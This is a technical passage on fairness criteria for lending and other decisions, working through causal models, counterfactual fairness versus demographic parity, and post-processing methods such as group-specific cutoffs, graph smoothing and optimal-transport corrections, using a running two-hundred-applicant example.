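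If the lender accepts everyone whose corrected score is above 0, it in effect applies separate cutoffs to the original score, 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1. It accepts 84% of good borrowers and 16% of would-be defaulters in each group, so equalized odds holds exactly. These cutoffs undo the profiling in the home-language story, but in the wealth story they give different decisions to equally wealthy people who are equally likely to repay. More data would not help the lender decide which story is true, because even with all three features it would find only that X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which fits either story.

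Hardt and colleagues did not specify what each person's features would have been in the other group, so their construction does not determine whose decision would change. Identifying those people requires a fuller causal model, and several such models fit the data.

### Three causal models of the two hundred applicants

In the running example, cutoffs of 7 and 5 accept the top 40% of each group. Suppose that group membership affects scores and that no other factor affects both group membership and scores. Each applicant then has two possible scores, one for each group, but the lender observes only one. The table of applicants shows the distribution of scores within each group, but not what score an applicant in one group would have had in the other.

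One possibility is that people would keep their rank if their group changed. An applicant who scores 6 in group 0 is between the 50th and 60th percentiles, and people at those percentiles in group 1 score 4. The lender would refuse this applicant in either group. An applicant who scores 7 in group 0 would score 5 in group 1, and the lender would accept them in either group. No decision changes, so the rule is counterfactually fair in this case.

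A person's ranks in the two groups could also be independent, as if the rank were redrawn at random when the group changed. Someone who has a loan would then have a 60% chance of being refused in the other group, and someone without a loan would have a 40% chance of getting one. The decision would change for 48% of people (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4). The definition fails for all 200 people because it compares each person's chance of getting a loan in the two groups, and that chance is 0 or 100% in their own group but 40% in the other.

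Finally, the ranks could be reversed. An applicant in group 0 who scores 10 would score 1 in group 1, while one who scores 1 would score 8 or more. The decision would change for the top 40% and the bottom 40%, and stay the same only for the middle 20%.

| Ranks in the other group | Would lose a loan (of 80 accepted) | Would gain a loan (of 120 refused) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 0 | 0 | 0% |
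| Redrawn at random | 48 | 48 | 48% |
| Reversed | 80 | 80 | 80% |

In all three models, the lender accepts 40 people from each group, so demographic parity holds. The models can also assign the same chance of repayment to each score. They then give the same results for equal opportunity, equalized odds and everything else the lender could calculate from its records.

The reversal also works in very simple models. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives one model in which Y is random noise and another in which Y is the same noise with its sign flipped whenever a second variable, X, is negative. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, both models produce the same distribution of data. But for a person with a positive X and a Y of 1.5, changing X to a negative value leaves Y at 1.5 in the first model and changes it to −1.5 in the second.

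### The general result

The same problem affects every rule that uses only score and group, unless it gives everyone the same chance of acceptance. For any other such rule, some causal model that fits the data perfectly makes the rule counterfactually unfair. The proof has two cases. Both use models in which group is independent of the background variables, meaning that the other factors that shape people's scores have the same distribution in both groups.

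Suppose the rule accepts the groups at different rates, such as the 40% and 15% that result from a common cutoff of 7. Since the groups have the same mix of background variables, moving everyone in group 0 to group 1 would lower their acceptance rate from 40% to 15%. But counterfactual fairness requires each person's chance of acceptance to stay the same, so the rule is not counterfactually fair in any model with independent background variables.

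Now suppose the rule accepts both groups at the same rate, m. Rank within each group is set by chance of acceptance, and in one possible model, changing a person's group reverses their rank. This model fits the data because each group keeps its own distribution of scores, and the rest of each application can vary with score and group as it does in the records. Not everyone has a chance of m, so at least one group contains people whose chance is higher. In the other group, these people would rank at the bottom, where the average chance is at most m. Some of them would therefore have a different chance, so the rule is unfair.

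The argument does not apply to a rule that gives everyone the same chance. That was also the only rule that satisfied the similarity condition under every metric.

A lender can use the first case as a test. If it is confident that group and the background variables are independent, unequal acceptance rates show that its rule is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* uses this reasoning to reach its Berkeley result. Hardt and colleagues' corrected score would fail the test, since it accepts 76% of group 1 and 24% of group −1.

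The equalized-odds rule for the two hundred applicants would also fail. It accepts an average of 45.5 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1, and it fails even if people would keep their ranks. Applicants in group 0 who score from 3 to 7 have a 31% chance of a loan, but if they were in group 1, the lender would certainly accept those who score 7 and refuse the others. Half of group 0 would therefore have a different chance.

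Something like the second case can happen when groups channel people into different fields, though few people would believe that the most creditworthy members of one group would have been the least creditworthy members of the other. In Dwork and colleagues' example, an employer selects for finance. If a talented minority engineer whom the employer rejects had belonged to the majority, they would have studied finance and been hired. If a less talented minority finance graduate whom the employer hires had belonged to the majority, they would have studied engineering and been rejected. The employer hires from both groups at the same rate, but the decision about nearly every applicant depends on their group.

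A lender may have good reason to rule out such a model for credit scores, but that reason would depend on causal knowledge that the lender cannot get from the scores.

Without the assumption of independence, more models fit the same table. Suppose that group has no effect on anyone's score, but members of group 1 are more likely to live in a region with few jobs, and living there lowers scores. Changing only an applicant's group would then not change their region or score. A common cutoff of 7 would therefore be counterfactually fair, although it accepts 40 people from one group and 15 from the other. Switching to cutoffs of 7 and 5 would introduce counterfactual unfairness to the 45 people who score 5 or 6, each of whom would have got the opposite decision in the other group.

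### Whether the two criteria are basically the same

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity and vice versa. If they are right, a lender that achieves demographic parity can achieve counterfactual fairness with little extra work.

They assume that background variables are independent of protected attributes. They think anyone who wants counterfactual fairness should accept this, because the background variables are supposed to capture what a person can control. If these variables depended on race or sex, so would a person's worthiness. From this assumption, they prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, using the same averaging argument as in the first case above.

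They also prove that a simple modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They define each person's background variable as the predictor's output for that person. Demographic parity gives this variable the same distribution in every group, as the premise requires. The new predictor outputs this variable. Changing a person's group does not change their background variables, so the prediction stays the same.

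For the two hundred applicants, the lender would assign a 1 to everyone it accepts and a 0 to everyone it refuses. It would then declare this number a trait that each person would keep in the other group. This claim is true if ranks are preserved, but false if they are redrawn or reversed.

Silva objects to this step because Rosenblatt and Witter treat a mathematical construct as a real cause, an error Silva calls reification and admits to having made too. The proof assumes what it needs to show, because calling the decision a background variable already implies that a change of group would not affect it. Rosenblatt and Witter openly build "a causal model of our choice", and they acknowledge an earlier proof that demographic parity is not enough once the model is specified. Their theorem is therefore correct if it means that the predictor is fair in some causal model, but an applicant needs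 it to be fair in the true one.

Silva gives a counterexample in which a person's two possible scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ. The predictor takes the observed score X, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

This gives Ŷ the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But if a person's Ŷ is z, their Ŷ in the other group would vary around ρz with a variance of 1 − ρ². The two values are certain to be equal only when ρ is 1. Data on scores and groups reveal both means and both standard deviations but not ρ, because nobody has a score in both groups.

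Silva's setup also makes it possible to calculate what happens between the extremes. Suppose that the lender accepts the top 40% of each group:

| Correlation ρ between a person's two scores | People whose decision would change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0 | 48% |
| −1 | 80% |

The problem arises even under ordinary assumptions. If the lender assumes a correlation as high as 0.9, one person in seven would still get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

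The dispute depends on whether people would keep their rank if their group were different. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) shows why rank matters using three mechanisms that fit the same data. Two preserve rank, so they agree on what would have happened to a person even though they assign that person different background values. The third does not preserve rank and gives a different answer. If ranks are preserved and group is independent of the background variables, cutoffs that accept the same top share of each group are counterfactually fair. Silva accepts that demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions of this kind, but considers this far less interesting than the result Rosenblatt and Witter claim.

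Zhang and colleagues assume that people keep their rank. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) reports that most work on what would have happened to particular individuals makes the same assumption, and considers the usual reasons for it legitimate. Preserving rank also extends more easily to many groups than reversing it, because if ranks reverse between groups 0 and 1 and again between groups 1 and 2, they must be the same in groups 0 and 2. In practice, then, Rosenblatt and Witter's argument has some merit for many existing methods, which bring the two criteria close together by making assumptions about ranks, though these are still causal assumptions.

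Silva also disputes that counterfactual fairness always implies demographic parity. It may not if the predictor uses variables that come before group in the causal order, or if the fairness requirement covers only some causal paths. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions under which the implication holds. One is that a person's features and group exactly determine the background variables the predictor uses.

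Rosenblatt and Witter support their argument with experiments on the law school data and two other datasets. They compared three methods from the original counterfactual fairness paper with two simple adjustments that match the distribution of predictions across groups. The simple adjustments did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. They also preserved the order of people within each group, which the causal methods often changed. Silva replies that Rosenblatt and Witter did not reproduce one of the three original methods, because they implemented it by just dropping the protected attributes. The failure of a predictor built on a wrong causal model also doesn't count against the definition of counterfactual fairness. The experiments do suggest that a lender whose goal is demographic parity should aim for it directly instead of building a causal model.

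### Effects that cancel out

A gap in acceptance rates can have several causes, and closing the gap does not remove them. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) divide the gap into three parts. The direct effect comes from the decision maker's use of group itself. The indirect effect runs through things that group affects, such as education. The spurious effect comes from factors that are associated with group but not caused by it, such as age in a profession where the women happen to be younger than the men.

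Four acceptance rates define these parts:

1. The actual rate in group 0.
2. The rate the same people would have if the decision maker treated them as members of group 1 but nothing else about them changed.
3. The rate they would have if everything that group affects changed as well.
4. The actual rate in group 1.

The direct effect is the change from the first rate to the second, the indirect effect is the change from the second to the third, and the spurious effect is the change from the third to the fourth. The three effects add up to the whole gap.

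The table applies this to the two hundred applicants in two cases, with figures in percentage points. In one case, group itself lowers scores, and in the other, living in a poorer region does.

| Cutoffs | What lowers group 1's scores | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for everyone | Group | 0 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| 7 and 5 | Group | +20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 for everyone | Region | 0 | 0 | −25 | −25 |
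| 7 and 5 | Region | +20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

The +20 arises because 60% of group 0 score 5 or higher, so applying group 1's cutoff to their existing scores would raise their acceptance rate from 40% to 60%. The disadvantage in scores then brings the rate back down to 40%. The sizes of the direct and indirect effects depend on whether the cutoff or the scores change first. If the scores change first, the effects are 25 points each. Plečko and Bareinboim propose averaging the results from the two orders.

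Separate cutoffs leave the scores unchanged, so they cannot remove whatever lowered one group's scores. They close the gap between groups by adding a direct effect of group membership on the decision, in the opposite direction. The exception is when the scores already include a direct penalty for group membership. If the model subtracted one point from everyone in group 1, lowering that group's cutoff by one point would remove the direct effect instead of adding one.

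Plečko and Bareinboim tested this on COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. They trained a model without a fairness constraint, then set a separate cutoff for each race to close the gap in predictions. The gap shrank substantially, but the direct, indirect and spurious effects did not all disappear. The same happened when they adjusted the training data or built a fairness constraint into training.

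They also proved a theorem about the last of these methods. In linear causal models with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap almost never has all three effects exactly equal to zero. The theorem does not cover separate cutoffs, but it suggests that closing a gap without regard to its causes normally leaves effects that cancel out.

In one of their examples, a company hires accountants on the basis of a test. At any given age, women do better than men, and older candidates of both sexes do better than younger ones. The women who apply are younger, because women tend to leave the profession earlier. With X equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, age Z and test score W are

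Z = −X + U_Z

W = X + Z + U_W

where U_Z and U_W are random numbers between 0 and 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives W = U_Z + U_W, so men and women have exactly the same distribution of test scores. The company hires a candidate with probability 1/(1 + e^(−W)), which depends only on the score, and it hires men and women at the same rate.

The direct effect is zero. The indirect effect of being a woman raises the chance of being hired, and the spurious effect of age lowers it by the same amount. Plečko and Bareinboim put each at 14 percentage points, although their equations give about 15. Group-based post-processing would change nothing, because the groups' scores and hiring rates already match. Yet a man would have scored a full point higher as a woman of the same age and had a better chance of being hired. Plečko and Bareinboim think the cancellation might be acceptable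 if women leave willingly for other work, but not if adverse conditions drive them out, and the hiring data are the same in either case.

Effects can also cancel for each individual, and then counterfactual fairness is satisfied. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women perform better than men by one unit on average, but a biased executive adds one unit to men's salaries. With X now equal to 1 for men, performance W and salary Y are

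W = −X + U_W

Y = X + W + U_Y

The two effects of X cancel, so each person would earn the same amount if their sex were different. Plečko and Bareinboim regard this as a flaw in counterfactual fairness, because the women are not paid for their better work. A path-specific version of the criterion could classify the executive's bonus as unfair, but the original definition cannot.

Even this verdict depends on an assumption about individuals. Plečko and Bareinboim change the model so that U_W counts positively for women and negatively for men. The data look the same because U_W is symmetric around zero, and the diagram of which variables affect which does not change. But a woman who performs one unit above the average for women would now earn two units less as a man. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* states that even the true diagram and unlimited data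 usually leave such individual questions open. Average effects are easier to establish. Both versions of the model put the executive's bonus at one unit, so a company that knew the diagram could measure the bias in its salaries without knowing what any particular woman would have earned as a man.

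## Post-processing that uses similarity information

Separate cutoffs violate the similarity condition because they don't account for which people are similar. A designer can add that information without changing the trained model, though few methods do. In the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 60% of the methods that address both group and individual fairness act during training, and only 19% adjust a finished model's outputs. The guarantees such an adjustment can offer depend on its inputs. Some methods still use only a score and a group, while others use the whole application file or judgments about pairs of people.

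### Parity first, similarity where possible

Dwork and colleagues proposed the earliest of these methods, "fair affirmative action", in the same paper as the similarity condition. They designed it for groups that are far apart under the metric, as in their example of a protected group that makes up a tenth of the population and falls mostly into the weaker of two clusters. With 1,000 people, the numbers are:

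| | Weaker cluster | Stronger cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A lender shows each person either a good loan offer or a poor one. Suppose that people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and people in different clusters are at distance 1. The Lipschitz condition then requires everyone in the weaker cluster to have the same chance, p, of getting the good offer, and everyone in the stronger cluster to have the same chance, q. The average chance is 0.9p + 0.1q in the protected group and 0.1p + 0.9q among everyone else. These averages are equal only if p = q. A lender that wants both full parity and full similarity must therefore give all 1,000 people the same chance, whatever their ability to repay.

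Dwork and colleagues keep parity, keep the similarity condition within each group, and relax it only between the groups. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Assign each protected person a lottery over the members of the other group. Similar protected people must get similar lotteries, and the lotteries together must cover the other group evenly. Among all assignments that meet these requirements, choose the one with the smallest average distance between a protected person and the person drawn.
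2. Find the lender's best Lipschitz rule for the other group alone, counting the lender's losses on the protected people assigned to each member as well as on the member.
3. Give each protected person the chance they would have if the lender drew someone from their lottery and applied the rule to that person.

Parity holds because the lotteries cover the other group evenly, so both groups have the same average chance of approval. Similarity holds within the protected group because similar people have similar lotteries and the lender applies the same rule to every draw. This kind of post-processing preserves the Lipschitz condition.

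In the example, the 10 protected people in the stronger cluster draw only from the stronger cluster. The 90 in the weaker cluster must draw from the stronger one with probability 8/9 for the lotteries to cover the other group evenly. Suppose the lender's rule for the other group shows the good offer to its stronger cluster and the poor one to its weaker cluster. Then 90% of each group sees the good offer. But a protected person in the weaker cluster has an 89% chance of seeing it, while an equally creditworthy person outside the protected group has no chance.

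Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on such differences. Each protected person's largest violation is the most by which their treatment breaks the similarity condition when compared with anyone in the other group. The average of these largest violations is at most the average distance from step 1. Here both averages are 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the groups are already close together, and even then it allows large violations for a few people.

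A lender could also impose parity and drop the condition between groups, but that would allow a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the lender chooses members of the protected group badly. Choosing the lotteries with the smallest distance guards against this, because the strongest protected applicants tend to be matched with strong applicants from the other group. Dwork and colleagues also allow the second step to ignore the lender's losses on protected people, for instance when the lender knows little about them.

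If the metric depends only on scores, as |r − r′|/9 does for the two hundred applicants, this whole procedure uses only score and group, so it must give some people with equal scores different chances unless it uses a rule no lender would want. It also can't match people by rank. Applicants in group 1 who score 1 would then draw people from group 0 who score 1 or 2, and applicants who score 2 would draw people who score 2 or 3. The total variation distance between these lotteries is 2/3, but the similarity condition allows only 1/9 for applicants one point apart. The lotteries therefore have to be more spread out, which increases the average distance and weakens the guarantee.

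### Replacing coin flips with curves

A rule for equalized odds often gives everyone between two cutoffs the same chance. Small and colleagues object that this wastes the information in the score and creates jumps at both cutoffs. In their rule for the 2003 TransUnion scores, white applicants who score 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, though the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant who scores 24.5 is only 1.03 times as likely to default as one who scores 25, but has no chance of a loan.

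They replace the constant chance with a curve that starts at 0 at the lower cutoff t₀ and reaches 1 at the upper cutoff t₁. If the constant chance was p, the curve passes through p at the score

τ = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀)

This choice keeps the curve's average height between the cutoffs equal to p. Small and colleagues offer four shapes, from two joined straight lines to a fourth-order polynomial. The designer then searches for cutoffs and a value of p that satisfy equalized odds. The search is needed because people are not spread evenly over the scores, so replacing the coin flip with a curve normally changes a group's error rates.

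For the two hundred applicants, a rule that raises group 0's probability of acceptance linearly from 0 at a score of 2 to 1 at a score of 10 nearly satisfies equalized odds. Group 0 then has a true positive rate of 62.7% and a false positive rate of 23.3%, compared with 63.1% and 24.1% for group 1, which has a cutoff score of 5.

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
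| Group 0, coin flip | 0% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group 0, sloping line | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Group 1, cutoff of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The line removes the jumps in group 0, and a higher score now always helps. But the line rises by 1/8 per point, slightly more than the 1/9 that the score metric allows. Small and colleagues guarantee only that the slope is finite, so it can still be too steep for a particular metric.

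The cliff in group 1 also remains, because Small and colleagues apply curves only to groups other than the one whose outcomes the score predicts worst. Hispanic applicants in the TransUnion data keep a single cutoff of 30, and African-American men in the COMPAS data on reoffending keep a single cutoff of 48. Small and colleagues also introduce a criterion that any chance available to members of one group should be available to members of every other. These single cutoffs violate it, because a Hispanic applicant, for example, can have a chance of 0 or 100% but nothing in between.

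Because the method uses only score and group, it can't remove the gap between people with equal scores in different groups. In the table above, the gap now affects seven scores instead of five, though it is smaller at most of the original five. Small and colleagues don't count this gap as a violation because they assume that people in different groups aren't similar, since different cutoffs apply to them. This reasoning is circular, because it uses the rule's unequal treatment of the groups to justify that treatment.

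Replacing the coin flips with curves barely affects group fairness or accuracy. With the most accurate cutoffs for each group, the difference in error rates between groups was 0.28 for TransUnion and 0.148 for COMPAS. Both the coin flips and the curves cut it to less than 0.0003. The switch changed accuracy by at most 0.016 percentage points for TransUnion, where it was about 82%, and 0.025 points for COMPAS, where it was about 67%. After the switch, White applicants who score 49.5 were 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as those who score 25.

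However, the new slopes differed between groups. Depending on the curve, one extra point on the credit score could raise a white applicant's chance by at most 3 to 9 percentage points, and a black applicant's by at most 9 to 42. A small error in the score could therefore change a black applicant's chance much more.

Xu and Strohmer's partial adjustments also use only a prediction and a group, so they can treat people with equal predictions differently.

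### Using the rest of the application file

A designer who can query the model can also see how its decision about a person changes when only the recorded group changes. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) uses this information to decide whose outcome to correct. The paper starts from the observation that a gap in acceptance rates depends only on how many people in each group get a loan, so a designer can choose whose decisions to change.

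The method runs the model twice on each member of the disadvantaged group in a set of past applications, once with the person's actual group and once with the other. The difference between the two scores is the person's individual bias score. The designer marks everyone whose bias score is above a threshold, chosen so that correcting their decisions brings the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates to between 0.8 and 1.25. The designer then trains a second model, the detector, to recognize such people from their other features. When the detector flags a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, the method uses the decision the original model makes with the applicant's group switched. All other decisions stay the same.

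The designer could skip the detector and check every applicant directly, but this becomes expensive when there are many protected attributes and the model's owner charges per query. The threshold also prevents overcorrection. Unlike separate cutoffs for equalized odds, the method does not require data on who repaid.

Lohia and colleagues tested the method on census income data, German credit records and COMPAS, using two protected attributes for each dataset and 25 random splits of the data. They compared it with equalized-odds post-processing and with an older method that changes the most uncertain predictions in favor of the disadvantaged group. They measured individual bias as the share of people whose decision changed with the group label. The new method reduced this bias the most on the German and COMPAS data. The older method reduced it more on the income data but lost some accuracy.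 Unlike the new method, both of the others sometimes increased individual bias.

The new method also consistently narrowed the gap between acceptance rates, but the older method narrowed it more in five of the six tasks. The new method preserved accuracy best and stayed close to the original model.

In the example of the two hundred applicants, separate cutoffs make the decisions about 45 people depend on their group label, which is consistent with the finding that repairs can increase individual bias.

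If the original model ignores group membership, every bias score is zero and the method has nothing to correct, even if the model relies on savings that unequal wages have reduced. The method can close a gap only to the extent that the model's direct use of the group label caused it. It also does not compare applicants with one another, so it cannot detect when two equally creditworthy people have very different scores.

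Methods from 2026 also use more than the score, but they mostly aim at group measures. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, average a model's predictions over counterfactual versions of each input to reduce the influence of protected attributes without retraining. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, mix the original model with a simpler one:

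f(x) = α(x) × f_original(x) + [1 − α(x)] × f_simple(x)

The weight α(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the person's features. A fitting procedure chooses the weights and the simpler model to reduce a group disparity while changing the original predictions as little as possible. The procedure needs group labels for past cases, but the finished rule does not need an applicant's group.

In experiments on eight datasets, Zhao and Ng reduced group disparities in a range of settings, with an adjustable loss of predictive performance. If the features leave out the group label, their method gives two people with identical features the same prediction, which separate cutoffs for each group can't guarantee. But it doesn't guarantee similar predictions for people whose features differ slightly, because it doesn't measure how similar people are.

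*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) covers a more direct repair that flips predictions so that people with the same non-sensitive features get the same outcome. If applied after separate cutoffs, it would undo the effect of those cutoffs for people whose non-sensitive features match. It too guarantees nothing for people whose features nearly match.

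### Smoothing scores over a graph

*Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that connects similar people in a graph and moves the model's outputs for them closer together. The method needs the original outputs and either a similarity metric or a human annotator's list of pairs who deserve similar treatment. It does not need the model's internal workings, the true outcomes or anyone's group membership.

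Let ŷᵢ be the original output for person i and fᵢ the adjusted one. The method chooses the adjusted outputs that minimize

Σᵢ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The first term penalizes departures from the original model, and the second penalizes differences in output between similar people. The weight Wᵢⱼ is large for similar pairs. If the designer has a metric, the weight is exp(−θd²) for people within a chosen distance d of each other and 0 for everyone else, where θ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If an annotator supplies the pairs, the weight is 1 for each listed pair and 0 otherwise. The designer sets λ to control the amount of smoothing.

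The problem has an exact solution:

f = (I + λL)⁻¹ ŷ

Here I is the identity matrix, and L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each person's total weight on the diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ everywhere else. For large datasets, the method instead updates one person at a time, replacing each output with a weighted average of that person's original output and their neighbors' current ones. It handles a new applicant with one such update.

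Smoothing can help the two equally creditworthy applicants, who scored 4 and 8 because one had a short credit file. If the graph connects only these two, with a weight of 1, setting λ = 1 moves their scores to 5.33 and 6.67. A larger λ moves both toward 6.

After smoothing, the lender would now refuse both people with a cutoff of 7, and would still accept one and refuse the other with a cutoff of 6. The graph records that the two should have similar scores, but not which score is right. This form of smoothing also never changes the total, so raising one person's score lowers someone else's.

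Petersen and colleagues compared smoothing with a strict version, which changes the original outputs as little as possible while satisfying a Lipschitz condition for every pair. The original model rated words as positive or negative. Its ratings varied across people's names, with a gap between names typical of white and black Americans. For 663 words and 94 names, the strict version had to satisfy about 286,000 constraints and took seven minutes, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second.

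Smoothing also preserved more accuracy at the same level of fairness, because it does not constrain dissimilar pairs. At a setting with 95% accuracy, it violated many of the constraints that limited the strict version to 89.4%, but almost all of these violations involved dissimilar words, and none involved a pair of names.

They then applied smoothing to two text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. One predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and the other identified toxic comments. A prediction counted as consistent if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped names and gendered pronouns in a biography or tried each of 50 identity words, such as "muslim" and "asian", in a comment. The table also includes a method that builds individual fairness into training. Accuracy is averaged over the classes so that common classes do not dominate.

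| Method | Occupations: accuracy | Occupations: consistent | Toxic comments: accuracy | Toxic comments: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Smoothing | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Smoothing, normalized | 83.4% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| Fairness in training | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

Smoothing removed most of the inconsistency in the occupation task and more than half of it in the other task, while lowering accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. These are good results for decisions about individuals, since consistency was measured on the final predictions and not just on the scores. But they come from a favorable kind of task, where nearly everyone would agree that changing a name should not change a person's predicted occupation. Two loan applicants with different incomes and debts are much harder to compare.

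The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. Petersen and colleagues proved that as the number of people grows and the graph links only increasingly close neighbors, the smoothing penalty approaches an average of the squared slope of the outputs under the metric. The penalty therefore discourages steep changes between similar people on average but does not rule them out for any particular pair. The basic version also gives more weight to regions with many people, so someone with an unusual profile gets less protection. The normalized version in the table weights all regions equally.

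Smoothing narrowed the racial gap in the word-rating task, although it does not aim for equal group rates. The gap narrowed because all names counted as similar, and if every name gets the same rating, the group averages must match. Smoothing won't necessarily close the gap between the two groups of loan applicants, because their scores differ.

### Guarantees from a sample of judgments

Smoothing with a metric requires distances between many pairs of individuals. Kim and colleagues give a method whose guarantee requires only a random sample of judged pairs and does not assume that the metric follows a simple pattern. The method can adjust the predictions of any trained model without its training data.

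The designer first fixes a large collection of comparisons, each of which is a set of pairs of people. One comparison might pair renters in group 0 who have steady jobs with renters in group 1 who have steady jobs. For every comparison S in the collection, the adjusted predictions f must satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The algorithm works in rounds. If the sampled judgments show that some comparison clearly breaks the condition, it adjusts the predictions to reduce the violation. Otherwise it moves them back toward the original model's. At the end, it averages the predictions from the rounds in which no comparison was clearly in violation.

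If the collection contained only the comparison between the two whole groups, and these were far apart on average, the lender could favor unqualified members of one group over qualified members of the other. A richer collection prevents this when it includes a comparison between the qualified members of both groups.

A comparison between people who are close on average also protects many individual pairs. Suppose the average distance in a comparison is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03. Predictions on a scale from −1 to 1 can then differ by at most 0.05 on average, so at least three quarters of the pairs must have predictions within 0.2 of each other. The guarantee does not specify which pairs these are, and an applicant can't tell whether they are in one.

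The number of judgments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants and minor factors, it is

log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²)

where |C| is the number of comparisons, δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ is the smallest share of sampled pairs that any comparison covers. With a million comparisons, δ and γ both at 5% and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 34,000 judgments. A million million comparisons would take about 61,000. This would be no help with the two hundred applicants, who form only 19,900 pairs, but 10,000 applicants form about 50 million.

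Kim and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. Any method with this guarantee needs a number of judgments proportional to log |C|. With fewer, its predictions are almost as poor as they would be with no judgments. Computing time is another obstacle, because each round requires a search of the collection for a violation. The search is fast if the comparisons have enough structure for a learning algorithm to exploit. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no method is fast for every collection.

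The guarantee for the adjusted predictions covers only the people in the batch, so the lender would have to rerun the procedure for new applicants. Kim and colleagues gave no experimental results, and the loss of accuracy on real data would depend on the metric and the comparisons.

They do suggest how a designer might use the metric to pursue group goals. One metric could follow credit scores, which tend to predict repayment accurately, while another could require similar treatment for the top percentiles of each group. The two could be combined, but somebody would have to choose the weights, which determine how far the lender departs from the scores to increase lending to a disadvantaged group.

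## Post-processing that uses a causal model

A causal model can be used to estimate what would have happened to an applicant in another group, which a lender can't learn from judging how alike applicants are. A designer with a causal model can make a trained predictor's outputs counterfactually fair without retraining it. The correction requires more than a score and a group, because causal models that fit the same scores and groups can differ on which applicants would have received a different decision in another group.

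### Parity among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each student has a hidden ability V, independent of group. Ability, group and luck produce the student's coursework, and coursework affects next year's grade, which a model predicts. The paper also assumes that a student's ability can be recovered exactly from coursework and group.

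To find a student's counterfactual, they infer the ability, switch the group, and draw new coursework at random from students of the same ability in the other group. They prove that counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity within each level of ability:

Pr(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 1), for every y and v

This is stricter than ordinary demographic parity. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so parity at every level of ability implies parity overall, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that half of each group in the running example is thrifty. Cutoffs of 7 and 5 accept 40 people from each group, but those accepted might include 35 thrifty people from group 0 and only 25 from group 1. A thrifty applicant would then have a 70% chance of a loan in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1.

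The correction ranks each person among members of the same group with the same ability. It then looks up the prediction at that rank in every group and averages them:

f_fair(x, a) = Σ_b w_b Q_{v,b}(F_{v,a}(f(x, a)))

Here f(x, a) is the original prediction for a person with features x in group a, and v is that person's ability. F_{v,a} gives the share of people in group a with ability v whose predictions are no higher than this person's. Q_{v,b} gives the prediction at that rank among people in group b with ability v, and w_b is group b's share of the population. If the original predictor is the best possible one, no predictor that satisfies parity within ability levels has a smaller expected squared error than the adjusted predictor.

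Suppose that five loan applicants from each group are equally thrifty and the groups are the same size:

| Rank, lowest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, group 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Original score, group 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Adjusted score, both groups | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

With a cutoff of 6 for both groups, the lender would originally have accepted three of these people from group 0 and one from group 1. After the adjustment, it accepts two from each. But applicants with an original score of 5 now have a 4 if they are in group 0 and a 6 if they are in group 1, so the method still violates the similarity condition under the score metric.

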